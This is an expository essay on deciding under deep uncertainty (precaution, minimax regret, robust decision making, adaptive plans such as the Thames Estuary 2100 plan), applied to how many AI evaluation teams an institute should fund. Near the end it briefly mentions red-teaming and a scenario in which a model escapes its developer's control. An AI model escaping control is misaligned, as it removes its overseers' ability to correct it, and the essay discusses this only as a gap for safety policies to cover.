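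Rawls never meant maximin to apply to every choice, and Stephen Gardiner built on his restrictions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner thinks maximin is reasonable when planners have no probabilities, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have, when they care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin secures, and when the alternatives could have unacceptable outcomes. He also requires the outcomes considered to be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller does not meet the first two conditions, because long airline records provide a reliable probability of a crash and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job.

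These conditions also explain why maximin goes wrong when a missing team does 1.1 million dollars of harm. No plan can cost more than 108 million, which an institute prepared to spend 100 million should be able to accept, and following maximin would mean giving up a possible saving of 80 million. With harm of 10 million per team, the conditions are closer to being met. The institute has no reliable probabilities, and funding 40 teams could cost as much as 640 million. It still has to decide whether it cares little about saving up to 80 million, which depends on what else it would do with the money.

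A Bayesian can reply that Gardiner has described the cases in which minimising expected cost gives the same answer as maximin. When the alternatives are terrible and the savings are small, even a low probability justifies planning on the highest forecast. This is true in many cases, but not all. If an institute's best guess is that the highest forecast has an 8% chance of being right, minimising expected cost leads it to fund 40 teams. But if its situation meets Gardiner's conditions and it has good reason to distrust that guess, it should fund 100.

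Much then depends on what counts as realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that others besides Gardiner set such a limit, which Henry Shue calls an "anti-paranoia requirement" and Carter and Peterson call a "de minimis requirement", after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Without it, a planner would have to prepare for every catastrophe that anyone could imagine. But if the institute decides that a need for 100 teams is realistic and a need for 1,000 is not, it has made a rough judgement of probability after all. That judgement is easier than choosing between 8% and 12%, though a lot of money may depend on it.

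### When precaution carries risks of its own

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. If a government bans nuclear power to prevent accidents, power companies may burn more coal, which harms people's lungs and warms the climate. If it delays a new drug until the evidence of safety is overwhelming, patients may die waiting. Sunstein argued that people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

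This problem doesn't arise in the evaluation-teams example, which is set up so that an unneeded team wastes money but does no other damage. But if the institute had to recruit its testers from laboratories that track dangerous viruses, funding 100 teams might make a pandemic more likely. A strong precautionary principle would then count against funding either 40 teams or 100.

Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) offers the most developed reply. He requires precautions to be proportional to the seriousness and plausibility of the threat, and he divides this requirement into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. If a plausible danger of serious harm is enough reason to ban nuclear power, and the ban itself creates such a danger, a planner cannot use that version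 of the principle to justify the ban. The planner has to find a different precaution or use a version that requires stronger evidence or a more serious harm before acting. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

The institute could pass this test by training new testers instead of hiring virus specialists, and by choosing the cheapest way to reach 100 teams. Steel's reply removes the paralysis as long as at least one option passes. Finding that option requires practical knowledge and can take the planner a lot of time.

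Neil Manson raised a more radical version of the objection, that for all anyone knows, a precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* compares this with a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering, and his critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes those who believe out of prudence. Manson's objection is a serious problem for planners who respond to mere possibilities, but those who accept only realistic dangers can ignore it if they apply that test to the precaution's side effects as well as to the original threat.

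*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar) defends the principle as political rather than moral, basing it on what contemporary societies wish to avoid. If this argument is right, a society can decide which dangers it refuses to accept and does not have to treat them all alike. The argument is hard to apply to AI because societies have not yet made that decision.

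In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) himself accepts precaution against catastrophes, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to expected cost, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and risk differs from uncertainty. The first two are reasons to calculate expected cost properly and act on it promptly, and only the third is a reason to use a different rule.

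### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similarly cautious conclusion in 2009 while still using probabilities. He was writing about climate change, where scientists have to estimate from limited data both the likely warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide and the spread around it. Weitzman showed that uncertainty about the spread produces a distribution with a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse.

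Suppose that each tenfold increase in the size of a disaster makes it ten times less likely but a hundred times more harmful. Each step then adds ten times as much to the expected harm as the one before, so the total has no limit. If the probabilities followed a bell curve, they would fall fast enough to keep the total finite. In Weitzman's model, the harm grows without limit because people value each lost dollar more as they get poorer, and the value of the last few dollars approaches infinity. The expected loss is infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

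Taken literally, the theorem implies that people today should give up almost everything to reduce the danger slightly. Weitzman did not recommend this. He suggested limiting the loss by placing a value on civilisation as a whole, as economists do for a human life. He argued that the answer then depends mainly on that limit and on the shape of the tail, and that no one can estimate either with any confidence.

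William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known models of the climate and the economy, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Otherwise, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis still works. He added that people don't spend unlimited amounts to avoid tiny risks of extinction from causes such as asteroids, as the theorem implies they would. In runs of his own model, a catastrophe required a very sensitive climate, very high damage from warming and governments that failed to respond. If governments learn in time that the climate is sensitive, they can cut emissions, which removes much of the tail.

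Nordhaus is right that the infinite result comes from the assumptions, but Weitzman's practical point still holds because a finite total can depend mostly on outcomes beyond the range of the data. The institute in the example doesn't have this problem because each missing team adds the same harm. If harm grew much faster than the shortage and the need had a fat tail, the highest of its three forecasts might be far too low. Nordhaus's reply about learning works only if there is enough time between the warning and the damage, and there would be little under the fastest AI forecasts.

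### The precautionary case for AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. In their view, the precautionary principle was designed for cases like this, in which scientists disagree about whether a threat exists at all. They point out that governments and courts have extended the principle from the environment to public health and food safety. They then combine it with the right to life. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that countries must exercise due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and in a later case against Australia it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. Human rights law does not bind private companies directly, so governments would have the duty to regulate the companies that build AI.

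Much of this is open to dispute. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had yet ruled authoritatively that the precautionary principle is part of general international law, and some scholars think it applies only to the environment. The European Court of Human Rights has required a "real and immediate risk" in cases about protecting particular people from violence. Druzin and colleagues also want regulators to keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their effects, but they concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. And a government with a duty of due diligence would still have to decide whether to prepare for 2027 or 2050.

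They are more convincing when they claim only that precaution can help to justify government action that others challenge, even if it does not oblige a government to act. In a dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a country setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. By analogy, a government that restricted AI because of the fastest credible forecasts would have a respectable defence even if most experts expected slower progress. It would still have to show that the forecasters were qualified, which is a legal counterpart of Gardiner's requirement that the outcomes be realistic.

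Critics such as John McGinnis reply that AI's benefits are certain and substantial while experts disagree about the existential danger, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, which is a different test from weighing all costs against all benefits. They add that Sunstein, whose work the critics cite, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign probabilities. This is a fair reading of Sunstein, but it doesn't answer his original objection that precaution can also cause harm. If slower AI development would delay treatments that save many lives, people would die because of the delay. The case for precaution depends on the difference between losing those benefits for a few years and losing everything permanently.

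Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that waiting for more knowledge can itself do harm. They regard AI as a complex system, in which damage can spread between many interacting parts and multiply, turning a small failure into a large one. The harm from delay therefore grows much faster than the burden of acting early. Lockdowns and border closures work best before a virus has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time the evidence is complete, the same measures may achieve little. If harm doubles every three months, a regulator who waits a year faces 16 times as much of it, while a year of extra safeguards costs only four times as much as three months of them.

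Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on less evidence. They give the example of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour from a model. If interim results show a dangerous ability, regulators might tighten safety standards without waiting for the final results, let alone studies of exactly how likely or large the harm would be.

They do not recommend this for every AI system. The lower threshold makes most sense for systems closely connected to others, such as power grids or financial markets, because an isolated system is less likely to start a chain of failures. The argument also depends on the losses from early action adding up rather than multiplying. That is plausible for an extra round of testing but much less so for a long halt to development, because progress in science and medicine also builds on itself, and the losses from a halt could multiply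 just as the harms do.

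## Limiting regret across the forecasts

Maximin takes no account of how much a cautious plan wastes if the danger turns out to be small. In *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule that counts this waste and still needs no probabilities. It compares each plan with the one the planner would have chosen with perfect foresight, and the difference between the two results is the plan's regret. Savage's rule, minimax regret, picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest:

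min over a of { max over s of [ best value possible in s − u(a, s) ] }

This rule usually leads to different choices than maximin, because harm that no plan could have prevented adds nothing to regret. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* notes that people sometimes confuse the two.

The economist Charles Manski is a leading advocate of the rule in public policy. He bases his case against probabilities on what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Assigning probabilities to the forecasts is a strong assumption, so Manski would have the planner list the forecasts that could be right without weighting them.

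### Why the answer is 92 teams

In the evaluation-teams example, the best plan in hindsight is to have exactly as many teams as the institute needs. Each unneeded team adds 1 million dollars of regret, and each missing team adds 9 million.

| Plan | Regret if the need is 20 (million dollars) | Regret if the need is 40 | Regret if the need is 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teams | 0 | 180 | 720 | 720 |
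| 40 teams | 20 | 0 | 540 | 540 |
| 92 teams | 72 | 52 | 72 | 72 |
| 100 teams | 80 | 60 | 0 | 80 |

If the institute could choose only 20, 40 or 100 teams, it would fund 100. It can do slightly better by stopping a little short of that. For each team it cuts from 100, its regret if it needs only 20 falls by 1 million, while its regret if it needs 100 rises by 9 million. The largest regret is as small as possible when the two are equal:

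a − 20 = 9 × (100 − a), so a = 92

The same calculation works for any pair of extreme forecasts, as long as each missing unit adds the same loss and so does each unneeded one:

plan = (excess cost × lowest forecast + shortfall cost × highest forecast) ÷ (excess cost + shortfall cost)

The plan with the smallest maximum regret is the lowest forecast plus the critical ratio times the distance to the highest. With a ratio of 0.9, the institute plans for 92 teams, nine-tenths of the way from 20 to 100. It would choose the same number by minimising expected cost if it thought every need between 20 and 100 equally likely. As long as unneeded teams cost something, the plan stays below the highest forecast, though it gets very close when a shortfall is far more costly. If each missing team costs 99 times as much as each unneeded one, the plan is just over 99 teams.

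In the earlier case where each missing team causes only 1.1 million dollars of harm, the plan that limits regret drops to about 27 teams. With the original probabilities, this plan costs about 3 million dollars more on average than the best plan, while the 100 teams that maximin requires cost 56 million more.

If each missing team causes 10 million in harm, funding 92 teams does not have the lowest expected cost under either set of probabilities used earlier, but it comes close under both. Its expected cost is 8 million higher than the best plan's if the highest forecast has a 20% chance, and about 10 million higher if it has an 8% chance. A board that cannot agree on the probability might accept that extra cost to avoid the argument. If the highest forecast turned out to have no chance, the institute would waste 52 million compared with funding 40 teams.

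### Six climate models as the possible truths

Climate scientists have dozens of models that give different projections and no agreed way to rank them. Many researchers average the projections. *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis* (Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio, 2021) instead treats six of the models as the possible truths, without assigning them weights.

They reduced each model to one number, the warming it predicts per trillion tonnes of carbon emitted, which ranges from 1.57°C to 2.44°C across the models. Their baseline was a scenario with high emissions and no climate policy. They assumed that the cost of cutting emissions grows with the square of the cuts and that the damage grows with the square of the warming. For each model, they calculated the path of emission cuts with the lowest total cost, discounting future costs at 5% a year. Then they calculated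 how much more each path would cost than the cheapest path if a different model were right.

The rule picks the path designed for FIO-ESM, a Chinese model with the third-lowest warming rate of the six. At worst, if the model with the most warming is right, this path costs about 4% more than the best one. A maximin planner would follow the path designed for that model, and would pay about 17% more than necessary if the model with the least warming were right. Manski and colleagues report a smallest maximum regret of 0.0175 in their working paper, but they calculate it from the worst path under each model. Their definition requires the worst model for each path, which gives 0.0207 and leads to the same choice of path.

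The chosen path is near the middle because cutting too little and cutting too much do similar harm in this model. Preparing for the lowest model when the highest is right causes only about a third more regret than the reverse mistake, whereas the loss from a missing evaluation team is nine times the loss from an unneeded one. The study also compares only six paths, each the best for one of the models, so a path in between might do better, just as 92 teams does better than 100.

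A follow-up paper, *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022), added disagreement about the discount rate, which determines how much less a planner counts later costs. Choosing the rate is partly a moral question, because it depends on how much people alive today should care about later generations. The paper combined the six models with seven rates from 1% to 7%, giving 42 possible truths, and repeated the analysis for nine combinations of abatement costs and climate damage. Every time, the rule chose the path for a 2% rate and one of the three models with the most warming. Peak warming stayed below 2°C in seven of the nine cases.

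DeCanio and colleagues also think the rule can help people with different values agree, because it limits how much worse the policy can be than the one each person thinks best. On the institute's board, a member who is sure that the need is 20 teams and one who is sure that it is 100 would each think that funding 92 is 72 million dollars worse than their preferred plan.

### Only the extreme forecasts count

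The choice of 92 teams depends only on the lowest and highest forecasts, 20 and 100. If fifty more models predicted a need for 40 teams, the institute would still fund 92. If the highest forecast were 1,000 teams instead of 100, the institute would fund 902, no matter how little its board trusted that forecast.

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. Suppose a planner takes 2027 and 2050 as the earliest and latest plausible dates for AGI, and each year of preparing too late is nine times as bad as each year of preparing too early. Under minimax regret, the planner should prepare for early 2029, even if nearly every forecaster expects something close to 2040. Moving the latest date to 2065 delays the target by only a year and a half, because the earliest date has nine times as much weight as the latest.

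The choice of discount-rate range also affects the climate results. DeCanio and colleagues put the total cost of climate change at 0.8% of the discounted value of future world output if the discount rate is 5%, but at 42% if it is 1%. Both figures assume no emission cuts and use one of the middle climate models. The largest regrets from doing too little therefore come from the low end of the range. They started the range at 1% because their model has no solution at zero, and a different starting point might have changed which policy minimizes the maximum regret.

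### Partial membership in the list of forecasts

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, a November preprint by Dominitz and Manski (2026), proposes a way to reduce the influence of forecasts that planners barely believe. In standard decision theory, the planner either counts a forecast as possible or excludes it. Dominitz and Manski let the planner include it partly, with a degree of membership between 0 and 1. The planner multiplies each plan's regret under each forecast by that forecast's degree of membership, then picks the plan whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

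If the institute gives the forecast of 100 teams a membership of one third and the forecasts of 20 and 40 full membership, it funds 80 teams instead of 92. If it gives all three full membership and adds a forecast of 1,000 teams with a membership of 0.01, it funds about 101 teams, compared with 902 if the added forecast also had full membership.

These weights resemble probabilities but don't have to add up to one, so a planner can add a forecast, or raise the membership of an existing one, without lowering the others. A Bayesian planner changes the probabilities when data arrive. Under minimax regret, Dominitz and Manski instead follow Wald, whose planner decides in advance how to respond to each possible result and so doesn't change the weights when the data arrive. That would be hard for the institute, which would have to foresee what future tests of AI models might show.

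Dominitz and Manski suggest that any reasonable rule with such weights should pass three tests. It should never prefer one plan to another that does at least as well under every forecast with positive weight and better under at least one. It should ignore forecasts with zero weight. And if it picks a plan that is best under some forecast, giving that forecast more weight should not make it switch to a plan that is worse under that forecast. Weighted minimax regret always passes all three tests, and so does adding up weighted results, as in expected cost.

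Weighted maximin can fail when every result is a gain, because multiplying by a membership of zero turns every result under an impossible forecast into zero. Zero is then the worst result for every plan, so the rule ranks all the plans equally. The rule can also fail the test about extra weight. Suppose plan A is worth 8 under one forecast and 5 under another, while plan B is worth 6 and 10. If the first forecast has a membership of one half and the second has full membership, A's worst weighted result is 4 and B's is 3, so the rule picks A. Giving the first forecast full membership raises these figures to 5 and 6, so the rule switches to B even though the first forecast favours A.

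The paper's example of this last failure assumes that all results are losses, but the failure occurs only with gains. Weighted maximin would pass both tests in the evaluation-teams example, where every result is a loss. The plan it selects can therefore depend on whether the planner describes the same results as gains or losses. Regret avoids this problem because the best plan under each forecast always has a regret of zero.

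The source of the memberships is much less clear. Dominitz and Manski plan to ask real decision-makers for them, but consider it an open question whether those people will find the idea useful. A board that could not agree whether the highest forecast has a 5% or a 30% chance of being right may find it no easier to agree on a membership of one third.

### Outcomes that nobody listed

The climate studies assume that one of the six models is right, although Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that all of them could be wrong. To allow for this, they add one unlisted outcome, with its own degree of membership, and limit how much worse one plan could be than another if that outcome occurs. A limit is necessary because, if the possible loss were infinite, even a tiny weight on the unlisted outcome would determine the choice.

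Suppose the institute is choosing between 92 teams and 150. Across its three forecasts, 150 teams could waste 58 million dollars more than 92, while 92 teams could cost at most 22 million more than 150, so 92 is the better choice. The institute then decides that if something unforeseen happens, having only 92 teams could cost up to 522 million more, which is the net loss from being 58 teams short. If the listed forecasts have full membership, it should switch to 150 teams when the unlisted outcome has a membership of at least one ninth.

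Dominitz and Manski present this as a version of the precautionary principle for cases in which most surprises are unpleasant and one option is much less exposed to them. They write that the earlier climate studies were too optimistic if warming could exceed every model's projection. Their method is more useful with minimax regret than with weighted sums, which may not rank the two plans when the limits are wide. With either rule, the planner still has to put a number on an outcome that nobody has described, and the 522 million in the example is a guess.

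### Options that nobody would choose

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out that adding an option no one would choose can change which plan has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose a contractor offers to do all the institute's testing for 20 million dollars if the need turns out to be 100 teams, but for 300 million if it is 20 or 40. The offer's largest regret is 280 million, so the institute turns it down. But the offer lowers the best possible cost when the need is 100 from 100 million to 20 million, which adds 80 million to the regret of every other plan in that case. Under minimax regret, the institute would now plan for 100 teams instead of 92. An institute that minimised expected cost would also reject the offer, but its choice among the other plans would not change.

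Many decision theorists regard this as a serious flaw, because a diner who prefers soup to salad should not switch to salad on hearing that the kitchen also has fish. Manski answers objections about consistency in general by arguing that decision theory should help people do well in the choice they actually face, and Dominitz and Manski repeat this argument. He sees no value in consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. On this view, if the contractor's offer is real, the institute gives up a chance to save 80 million dollars and can reasonably take that into account.

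This is a good answer for one planner with a fixed set of options, but the members of a board can propose new ones. Someone who wanted 100 teams could ask the contractor for another offer just to change the result. The board could prevent this by settling the list of options before anyone calculates the regrets, though it might then have to exclude a useful offer that arrived late.

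## Plans that work under many forecasts and can be changed

Every rule described so far starts from a list of forecasts and ends with one fixed number of teams. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND think that planners facing deep uncertainty should instead start from a plan and look for the conditions that would make it fail, rather than try to choose a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that predicting first and then acting on the prediction works well when the prediction is accurate and undisputed. Otherwise it tends to produce gridlock, because people argue about projections instead of solutions, or overconfidence, because they pick a plan that fails when events take another course. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that relying on predictions in such conditions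 can undermine trust. RAND's 2026 report on forecasting AGI takes a similar view.

### Finding the futures in which a plan fails

The RAND method, called robust decision making, has four steps. The group first agrees on its goals, the plans worth considering and the things it doesn't know. Analysts then run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time. Next, they search the results for the combination of conditions that best separates the failures from the successes. Finally, the group compares ways to make the plan less vulnerable to those conditions, revises it and tests it again, until it has a plan that does reasonably well in a wide range of futures.

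Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and it ignored climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 futures up to 2030 and counted a failure whenever total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200. Costs rose that much only when three things happened together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

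The agency therefore knew what to watch for, even without an estimate of how likely the combination was. RAND then tested the plan with the same early investments and one extra rule. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap had grown beyond a preset size. This alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency also decided to expand its recycling and its storage of water from wet years immediately, which cut the failures to 25. Making every proposed improvement at once would have removed nearly all of them, but it would have been much harder to carry out.

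In a second case, the conclusion depended on one assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government bodies had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two largely determined the result: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. If the two bodies had assumed almost any share above zero, they would have concluded that renewal would save taxpayers money.

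Both accounts come from the people who developed the method, and the water agency's results are counts of model runs. Those runs assume, for example, that the agency would act when the gap appeared. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) point out in *Tough enough?* that the method is too young to have a track record, since the outcomes of most decisions it has informed won't be known for decades.

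### Does counting futures bring the probabilities back?

Mogensen and Thorstad also raise a more basic objection. People who use the method often prefer the plan that does acceptably well in the largest number of futures. But exactly one of those futures will happen, so counting them equally has the same effect as giving each the same probability. A planner who rejected probabilities at the start is therefore still using them, and they depend on which futures the planner chose to run.

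In the evaluation-teams example, suppose the institute calls a plan acceptable if its regret is at most 50 million dollars. If the futures are the three forecasts of 20, 40 and 100 teams, a plan for 40 teams is acceptable in two of the three and a plan for 100 in only one. If the futures are instead every whole number from 20 to 100, the plan for 40 is acceptable in 26 of the 81 and the plan for 100 in 51. The choice of futures changes the preferred plan from 40 teams to 100, even though the institute has learned nothing new about the need for teams.

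Mogensen and Thorstad offer one possible reply. The planner could count probability distributions instead of futures, and prefer the plan that does acceptably well on average under more of them. If the evidence is too thin to support any single distribution, none of them is the "true" one, and counting them does not assign a probability to any of them being correct. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure this will persuade people. Writers on robust decision making often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a true distribution exists, and most analyses count futures rather than distributions.

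A better reply is that analysts don't have to count at all. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking what people would have to believe to reject one plan and choose another. For the institute, this means the board again has to decide whether the highest forecast falls above or below the 10% threshold. That answers the objection to the analysis, but it doesn't settle the board's disagreement. The board can avoid this disagreement only by finding a plan that all its members would accept, most likely one they can change later.

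### Signals and triggers

An adaptive plan starts with limited steps and states in advance which signals will trigger more. The water agency's check every five years is a simple example. With adaptive pathways, planners work out how much conditions can change before each measure stops working, and which measures could follow it. They often draw the results as a metro map, where each line is a policy and each interchange is a chance to switch. Some lines end early because a previous choice has ruled out every later option.

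Planners have to set each trigger early enough to build the next measure before they need it:

trigger level = level the current measure can cope with − (rate of change × lead time)

Suppose a city's flood walls protect against a sea-level rise of up to 60 cm, and the next measure takes 25 years to build. If the sea rises by 9 mm a year, it will rise 22.5 cm during construction, so work has to start by the time the rise reaches 37.5 cm. If the sea rises by 27 mm a year, it will rise 67.5 cm during construction, so work has to start before the sea rises at all. A city that started work at 37.5 cm and then faced the faster rise would lack adequate protection for nearly 17 years.

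The range of possible triggers is even wider for AI. Suppose the institute will need its extra teams when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 1,600 hours, and training the teams still takes two years. If the slowest of METR's three trends holds, the institute should start hiring when time horizons reach about 120 hours. If the fastest holds, it should start at about five hours, roughly METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Planners who use triggers therefore still have to decide which trend to guard against, but a cautious trigger commits them only to the next step rather than to a full plan for 100 teams.

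### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's tidal defences are the best-known example of adaptive pathways. Engineers designed the Thames Barrier, a movable flood barrier east of the city, to last until 2030, using climate assumptions from the early 1970s. A major change to the defences could take 20 to 30 years, so work on a new strategy began in 2003. According to *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, the project used pathways because future extreme water levels were deeply uncertain and the works would be long-lived, with high, unrecoverable costs.

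The government approved the plan in 2012. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016) reports that the plan allows for a sea-level rise of 90 cm by 2100, but London can adapt it to a rise of up to 2.7 metres. At the time, 350 km of walls and embankments, along with barriers, gates and pumping stations, protected 1.25 million people and £200 billion worth of property.

The planners used these two figures for different purposes. They used the 2.7-metre scenario to test the options, rather than building the first works to withstand it. They checked whether London could still protect itself if the sea rose three times as far as expected, and whether any early step would make that harder. This let them leave the most expensive works for later without assuming they would never need them.

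British climate scientists call such an extreme scenario "H++" (high-plus-plus), and engineers also use it to test plans for nuclear sites. Weeks, Allison and colleagues warn in *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* that the existing 2009 version does not reflect newer research on how ice sheets become unstable. An extreme scenario can go out of date, like a central forecast, so a plan that passed the old test might fail a new one.

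The Environment Agency monitors the estuary every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) describes the first ten-year review, which covered ten indicators, from sea level and river flows to people and property. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*, sea-level rise had accelerated in recent decades, and climate change was making the defences deteriorate faster, though most were still in good condition. The review also found that the agency needed to understand better how it would manage Barrier closures. By then the plan covered 1.42 million people, 586,000 homes and £321 billion of residential property.

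The Environment Agency updated the plan in 2023 and announced that work to raise the defences has to start about 15 years earlier than it had originally thought (*Thames Estuary 2100*, Farming News). In August 2026, it added a summary of the latest check, a 15-year monitoring review, to the plan.

London's experience is good evidence that regular monitoring can change a plan decades before a disaster. It is too early to know whether the city will build the larger works in time. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, so many other owners have to act when it tells them to. Sea level changes over decades and gauges measure it directly, an advantage that few planners for AI can count on.

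### What it is worth to wait

Two papers published in 1974 explain why keeping options open has economic value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that cannot be restored once it is developed, but can still be developed later if its owner waits. If the owner expects to learn more about the land's value, developing it now must bring a larger benefit than a comparison of average gains and losses would require. This is true even for an owner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result, showing that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose irreversible options too often. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value of being able to decide later.

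The argument does not always favour doing less now, because nobody can undo the harm from an untested model, just as the institute can't recover the money it spends on an unneeded team. Waiting is valuable only if the institute can still add teams after it learns it needs them.

Until now the example has ruled out late hiring. Suppose the institute can instead add teams later at 1.5 million dollars each if a warning comes in time, which happens with probability *q*. The warning shows exactly how many teams it needs. Without a warning, each missing team still leads to 10 million dollars of harm. A team that is needed but missing from the initial plan then costs, on average:

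1.5*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 − 8.5*q* million dollars

With the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected costs in millions of dollars are:

- starting with 100 teams: 100
- starting with 40 teams: 40 + 0.2 × 60 × (10 − 8.5*q*) = 160 − 102*q*
- starting with 20 teams: 20 + (0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 80) × (10 − 8.5*q*) = 240 − 187*q*

Starting with 40 is cheaper than committing to 100 when *q* is above 60 ÷ 102, or about 0.59. Starting with 20 is cheaper than starting with 40 when *q* is above 80 ÷ 85, or about 0.94.

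| Chance of a timely warning | Start with 20 (million dollars) | Start with 40 | Start with 100 | Best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 160 | 100 | 100 teams |
| 0.5 | 146.5 | 109 | 100 | 100 teams |
| 0.8 | 90.4 | 78.4 | 100 | 40 teams |
| 1 | 53 | 58 | 100 | 20 teams |

If the chance of a warning is 0.8, being able to add teams later saves the institute 21.6 million dollars on average compared with committing to 100 teams at once. When the institute starts with 40 teams, each extra percentage point in the chance of a warning saves about 1 million dollars, so it could reasonably spend up to 10 million on tests that raise the chance from 0.7 to 0.8.

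With a reliable warning, the board can also agree on a first step while still disagreeing about the forecast. If *q* is between about 0.78 and 0.89, the members at 5% and 30% should both want to start with 40 teams, provided they split the remaining probability as before.

However, somebody has to estimate *q*, and an average could mislead the board. The choice between 40 and 100 teams depends on the chance of a timely warning if the institute turns out to need 100. That is probably the case in which AI is improving fastest and the institute has the least time to respond. If the chance of a timely warning is 90% when progress is slow but only 40% when it is fast, the institute should commit to 100 teams, even though most warnings would arrive in time.

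### Applying this to AI

Whether AI developers and governments can safely wait therefore depends partly on how soon tests would detect a dangerous ability. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models this delay. It uses METR's earlier finding that time horizons doubled about every seven months, and it assumes that testing an AI system on a task twice as long costs about twice as much. Testers with a tight budget drop the longest tasks first. Bova then simulated quarterly tests from 2025 to 2030 to see when they would detect that AI had passed a time horizon of roughly two weeks.

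The result depended on how the testers scored the tasks. One method added up success rates, weighting harder tasks more, much as many current tests implicitly do. With a reduced budget, this method detected the change late, and sometimes never, because a system cannot earn points on tasks the testers have dropped. METR's method fits a curve relating success to task length, and it still worked well under large budget cuts because the curve can extend beyond the tasks tested. However, the simulated systems followed exactly the kind of curve that METR's method assumes, and real systems may not, especially on tasks much longer than any tested so far.

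Some researchers want to go further and build exploratory models of AI governance. The models would generate tens of thousands of futures, combining, for example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan with different levels of American chip production and different Dutch governments, which would decide whether to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Think tanks could then look for the combinations that would make their policies fail, much as the water agency did. But think tanks using the same model would share its blind spots. Governments and companies also keep many of the most useful signals secret, so outsiders might see them only when it was already time to act.

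*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the RAND approach to AI companies' safety policies and finds a "robustness gap". Several companies have already set triggers by promising to hold back a model that reaches a certain level of ability until they have stronger safeguards. But each company's triggers cover only its own models and treat each category of danger separately. Mengesha finds no clear triggers or response plans for a model that escapes its developer's control without being able to improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. Companies and officials might discuss what to do about such a crisis for the first time while it is happening.

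Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The body running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing power, and some might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha admits that companies could file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out. They might also lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list. The paper argues for using robust decision making but doesn't run any plans through simulated futures, so it doesn't yet show what the method would recommend.

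The registry is part of a broader argument for funding response as well as prevention. Mengesha accepts that prevention still has the highest expected value against existential risks, but argues that some additional money might do more good if spent on response, which has received much less attention. If prevention worked 99% of the time and companies relied on it on 100 independent occasions, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. Mengesha does not estimate how much harm a given amount of response capacity would avert, so the argument supports spending more on response but cannot be used to set the amount.

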